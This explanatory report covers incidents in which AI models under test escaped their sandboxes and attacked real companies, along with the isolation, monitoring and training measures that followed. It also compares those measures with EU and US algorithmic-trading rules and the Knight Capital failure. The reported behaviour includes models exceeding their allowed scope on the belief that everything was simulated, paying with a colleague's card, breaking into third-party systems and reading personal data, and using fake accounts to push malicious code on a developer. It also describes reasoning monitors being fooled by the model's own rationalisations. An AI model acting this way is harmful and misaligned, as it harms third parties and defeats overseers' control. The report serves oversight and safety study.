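Training may have encouraged the habit. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses it is in one will usually be right. In one training task, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts excused in this way in about 0.025 per cent of the model's training episodes, and they became rarer as training went on. Anthropic found no single root cause.

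### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, which lies in how people set up and supervise a system, than to an alignment failure, which lies in what the model itself is disposed to do. Its models had received false information, pursued only the task they were given, and arguably had reason to think everything they could reach was part of that task.

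The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations, because the same partner built every environment. The models also responded to clear instructions and permission to stop. When researchers told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

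A fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, shows the harm of leaving a model no working way to quit. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system and read someone's personal information. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos describes this model as "fundamentally confused about what is happening".

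In a letter of 2 September, the US congressman Casar (2026) objected that an incident from April had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that a model had reached a correct conclusion and then reasoned its way out of it. He added that while Anthropic withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could check its claim that its usual safeguards would have prevented the attacks. He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth, which its first search had missed. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript and reported that a scan of 481 million transcripts had found no other cases as severe.

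By then Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have based "such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the model's own statements. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, which favours conclusions that let the model continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately switched on internet access, so the results are harder to explain as an operational failure. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes a run in which the model mistook an unrelated software project for part of its target and tried to add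 malicious code to it. After the developer refused the code, the model used fake accounts to apply pressure, but the developer refused again.

Anthropic reran that case too. When researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn of harm to real people, the share of reruns in which the model went ahead fell from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of reruns, and in 5 per cent when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real.

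Anthropic is probably right that sealed networks would have prevented the incidents in the July disclosure, since the models reached real companies through an open connection. But that connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after it had recognised a real company, or why Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when it had more evidence that the internet was real. Those are faults in the models, and another tester's mistake could expose them again.

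### Checking isolation without trusting the prompt

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out rules for partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, a test environment should have no outside connection except to the model, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them under these rules.

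The check has to cover every machine that the model might take over. The research model reached the internet through its practice targets, so testing only its own machine could have missed that route.

Partners should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for a solution outside the exercise. The prompt should list what is in and out of scope, and state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of facts ("You do not have internet access"). If a misconfigured network gives the model internet access, the instruction still applies, but the statement of fact becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as fake.

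However, instructions can lose their effect during a long run. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before its next action, it stopped in 90 per cent of reruns, but this fell to 40 per cent when there were three turns between the reminder and the action. The original run lasted 1,881 actions, so the model might not have kept following a limit stated once at the start.

### Monitoring during the run

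In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents.

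A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can make the same mistake as the model. One monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when it ran without the reasoning. But it caught the research model only because the harm appeared in that model's reasoning. A tester should run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

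In a sealed environment, a firewall can serve as a much simpler alarm. Any connection to an outside address is a fault, regardless of the model's reasoning, so the firewall can report it and cut it off. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

### Training models to stop when in doubt

An agent that can't tell whether its actions have real effects should act as if they do. Anthropic already trains for part of this by giving the model deliberately impossible tasks and rewarding it only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

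Anthropic had a few early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, and it made one version of the model with them and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

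This training could make hacking tests less informative if a model refuses to attack a practice machine because it might be real. Giving the model a clear list of machines it may attack avoids most of that problem, since it can attack those and leave everything else alone without deciding what is real.

Newer models do better, although the reason is uncertain. In 150 runs of a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which in this case was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the newer models improved because they were trained better or because they recognised the test. If they recognised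 the test, the improvement might not carry over to real systems.

METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is investigating the original incidents and has access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. METR's report of 5 November on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

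On 24 November, Anthropic published results from Siren, a test of whether models doing routine tasks would use resources outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports misuse in 25.8 per cent of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Stating the rules reduced the attempts. These rates don't predict everyday behaviour, but even 0.6 per cent of 141,006 runs would be about 850 cases. In its documentation, Anthropic warns customers not to treat a model's behaviour as a security control and advises them to restrict the model's network access to the destinations it needs.

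## How trading law governs the move from testing to live orders

After its models broke into real companies, Anthropic wrote its own rules for keeping tests separate from the outside world, which it can change at any time. Firms that trade shares by computer face a similar problem, but they have to follow laws on it, which have applied in the United States since 2011.

A trading firm usually develops a strategy by running it on past prices or in a simulated market. If the results are good, the firm connects the strategy to an exchange, where it sends real orders too quickly for anyone to review each one. The optimizer's curse also applies, because a firm that tries a thousand strategies on the same past prices will probably keep one that was partly lucky. In a real market, a large order also moves the price, and a test on past prices doesn't capture that effect.

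Trading rules are meant to stop a faulty strategy from ruining the firm or disrupting the market, whatever caused the fault. They aren't meant to correct these forecasts, and a strategy that steadily loses money is legal.

### Where advice ends and trading begins

The main EU rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which adds technical detail to MiFID II, the EU's law on financial markets. They have applied since 3 January 2018. Legal databases list no amendments, and the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, still uses the same articles in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

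The rules on algorithmic trading don't cover software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, as long as the trader's order isn't automated either. ESMA treats an order as algorithmic trading if a computer sets its timing, price or quantity, even when a trader has to authorise it. A firm that requires human approval must therefore still test its software and limit its orders. This requirement is wise, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

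### From the test system to the first live order

Article 7 requires firms to test their algorithms in an environment separate from production. The European Commission defines production to include order routing, market data, databases and risk controls as well as the trading software. A firm may use an exchange's or vendor's test environment, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. Anthropic and its partner Irregular had no such clear rule when each misunderstood what the other had done about internet access.

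The tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and keeps working in a stressed market. The firm also checks that its software communicates properly with the exchange's. A person chosen by senior management then authorises the deployment. For each later change, the firm records what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

Before the first live order, Article 8 requires preset limits on four things:

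- the number of financial instruments that the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the size of the positions it builds up
- the number of trading venues it uses

Under the regulation's preamble, these limits should be cautious and the firm should monitor a new algorithm more closely. Google similarly restricted its cooling software to a narrow operating range. But the regulation gives no figures for the limits and doesn't specify the evidence a firm needs before raising them, so a firm could start with cautious limits and relax them after one good week.

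Article 11 requires a review before any material change to the live system. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider testing again, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Repeated testing would be demanding for the owner of a controller like BCOOLER, which retrained daily. The owner would need automatic tests, such as the unit tests BCOOLER's team wrote.

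### One order against the limits

Article 15 lists the checks that every order must pass before it reaches an exchange. Suppose a strategy wants to buy 4,000 shares at €50.20 when the last price was €50. The firm already holds €700,000 of shares and has another €120,000 of buy orders waiting at the exchange. (The order and the limits are invented.)

| Control | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
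| Price collar | €48.50 to €51.50 | €50.20 | Accepted |
| Maximum order value | €250,000 | €200,800 | Accepted |
| Maximum order volume | 5,000 shares | 4,000 shares | Accepted |
| Maximum messages | 50 a second | 13th this second | Accepted |
| Repeated executions | 20 | 8th | Accepted |
| Total exposure | €1,000,000 | €1,020,800 | Blocked |

If the firm had counted only the shares it already held, its exposure would have come to €900,800, so the order would have passed. Article 15 requires firms to count orders towards the basic limits as soon as they send them, and firms need to do the same for an exposure limit.

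Suppose a fault makes the strategy buy 100 shares repeatedly. Each order costs €5,020, which is well within the limits on price, value and volume. After 20 repeats, when the strategy has spent about €100,000, the software disables it, and only a designated member of staff can turn it back on. Without the limit on repeats, the exposure limit would block the 36th order. Without either limit, the buying would continue until someone noticed.

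Firms often split a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders, so checking each child separately isn't enough. ESMA expects firms to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent, to catch loops that send too many child orders.

It also distinguishes soft blocks, which are warnings a trader can dismiss, from hard blocks, which a trader must not be able to override or get around by splitting the order into smaller ones. In exceptional cases the firm may still send a blocked order, but the risk department must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. Firms are also expected to count how often each control is triggered. Neither Google nor Yokogawa has published these counts for its controller.

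### Watching and stopping

Under Article 16, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it while it trades, and so must a risk function that doesn't report to that trader. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event. Staff then need time to understand the alert, so monitoring can't replace the automatic limits.

Article 12 of the regulation requires "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders at every venue. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling orders doesn't stop a faulty algorithm from sending more. Article 14 separately requires arrangements to shut down the algorithm without disrupting the market and to manage its remaining positions.

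The exchange provides a second barrier that works even if the firm's own controls fail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second. Venues must also be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its unexecuted orders.

### The US market access rule

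The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the rule's main requirements. A broker's controls must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

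The US rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and leaves most of the details to the broker, while the EU regulation lists specific controls. The US approach suits many kinds of business, but it makes it easier for a broker to convince itself that its existing controls are enough.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC found that a mistake in installing software cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

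The fault was in a router, the software that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

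In July 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. On 27 July, Knight began copying the code to the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

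When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had its counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders and more than 4 million executions, for 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

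Knight made roughly 1,500 executions a second, averaging about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have let nearly all of them through. Knight had a price limit, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

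Senior staff saw a large position building in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

The router stayed connected while Knight's engineers looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

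The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost on the trades.

### Which control would have stopped it

The Knight case shows how quickly an automated system can do damage when nothing outside it can block its actions. It isn't evidence of how AI agents misbehave, because Knight's router was conventional software that had no learned model and made no forecasts, and the eighth server ran its old code as written. The SEC identified a missing safeguard at each stage.

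| When | Missing control | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A new test of Power Peg after the counter moved | Shown that it no longer stopped |
| Late July 2012 | A second person to check the installation | Found the missed server |
| 8:01 to 9:30 on 1 August | Error messages treated as alerts | Given staff almost an hour and a half to fix the fault |
| The first excess order | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Blocked child orders for parents that were already full |
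| Soon afterwards | A firm-wide capital threshold linked to order entry | Blocked all further orders above the threshold |
| The next 45 minutes | Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | Stopped the trading before anyone had found the cause |

The second check would have taken the least effort. An owner would gain the most from copying the comparison at the router, because it works even if nobody foresaw the particular fault. A function that only cancelled unexecuted orders would have achieved little, since the router would have kept sending new ones.

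The market access rule had been in force for a year. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule but, by mistake, did not certify that the controls complied.

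Knight had also been warned ten months earlier. In October 2011 it ran a weekend disaster recovery test using test data, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate real quotes. The error cost nearly $7.5 million. This is the reverse of the mistake the Claude models made, because the software treated simulated data as real. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't look for other systems that could send erroneous orders.

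### What regulators say about AI in trading

The EU trading rules apply to an order whether a simple formula or a neural network produced it, although they don't mention AI. ESMA notes that some firms now use reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software turns into orders, often without human intervention. It wants firms to consider the full range of those signals when they set their limits. The EU AI Act doesn't currently list AI trading as a high-risk use, so the older trading rules are still the main ones that apply to it.

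The briefing also concludes that trading algorithms should be explainable, because the regulation requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how they work. It doesn't specify what counts as an adequate explanation of a neural network. A firm can test a hard limit on order value without explaining the algorithm, which makes the limit a more dependable safeguard than explainability.

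ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding. The briefing followed a 2024 review that found most firms had pre-trade controls, but these varied and were "not always robust". The regulation had applied for six years by then, so a detailed list of mandatory controls doesn't ensure that firms set them well.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, added AI agents to its annual guidance in the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The risks it names include agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. It also names poorly designed rewards. For generative AI in general, the report covers logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use, as Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight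 Report* (2025) explains. A firm would need both records to reconstruct why an agent had placed an order.

Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's obligations shift materially once an AI system can act instead of only producing text. But FINRA presents its suggestions about agents as steps that firms "may want to consider" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025), and FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that its observations create no new requirements. A firm's legal duties are unchanged, but it has more to do to meet them when its software can act.

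FINRA is still gathering information about AI agents, and in January 2026 one of its executives, Greg Ruppert, invited firms to describe how they are approaching them, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). The market access rule already sets a hard limit for agents that place orders through a broker, but not for agents that email customers or change their records.

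### What carries over to other agents

Trading limits work well because every order has a price and a size. A firm can multiply the two to get each order's value, add up the values of thousands of orders and compare the total with its capital. The actions of some other agents can be measured in a similar way, such as by the level in a water tank or the megawatts that a grid controller disconnects. An agent that sends emails, deletes files and changes permissions has no single unit for adding up its actions.

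The PocketOS agent sent only one command, so no limit on the number or rate of commands would have stopped it. A daily cap of 100 deleted records would not distinguish deleting 100 duplicate entries from deleting the 100 largest customers. The owner of such an agent therefore needs separate limits for different kinds of action, and an outright ban or an approval gate where no sensible number exists.

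Where a cap makes sense, it should apply to the running total. An agent blocked from deleting 1,000 records at once might delete them ten at a time, much as a trader might split a blocked order into smaller ones. The agent could do this without intending to evade the limit, since smaller batches are an obvious thing to try after an error message.

A stop function also doesn't undo completed actions. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions and had to take a loss on them. Knight could sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold, but a leaked password or an email that a customer has already read can't be taken back.

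Stopping a trading algorithm is also safer than stopping many other agents. The firm may miss profits and its existing positions may lose value, but a data centre will overheat if its cooling stops. An agent that controls physical equipment therefore needs a fallback as well as a stop button.

Like an exchange with its own separate barrier, a company that runs a database or a payment service can refuse or delay a dangerous command no matter which software agent sent it. Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours. EU law requires exchanges to have their barriers in place beforehand, whereas Railway extended its delay to commands from software only after the PocketOS deletion.

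The rules on responsibility need the least adaptation. Any owner can name the person who authorises each new version of an agent, record every change, and require someone other than the agent's developers to approve higher limits. The person who approves the limits can also check the installation on every server, including those assumed to be up to date.
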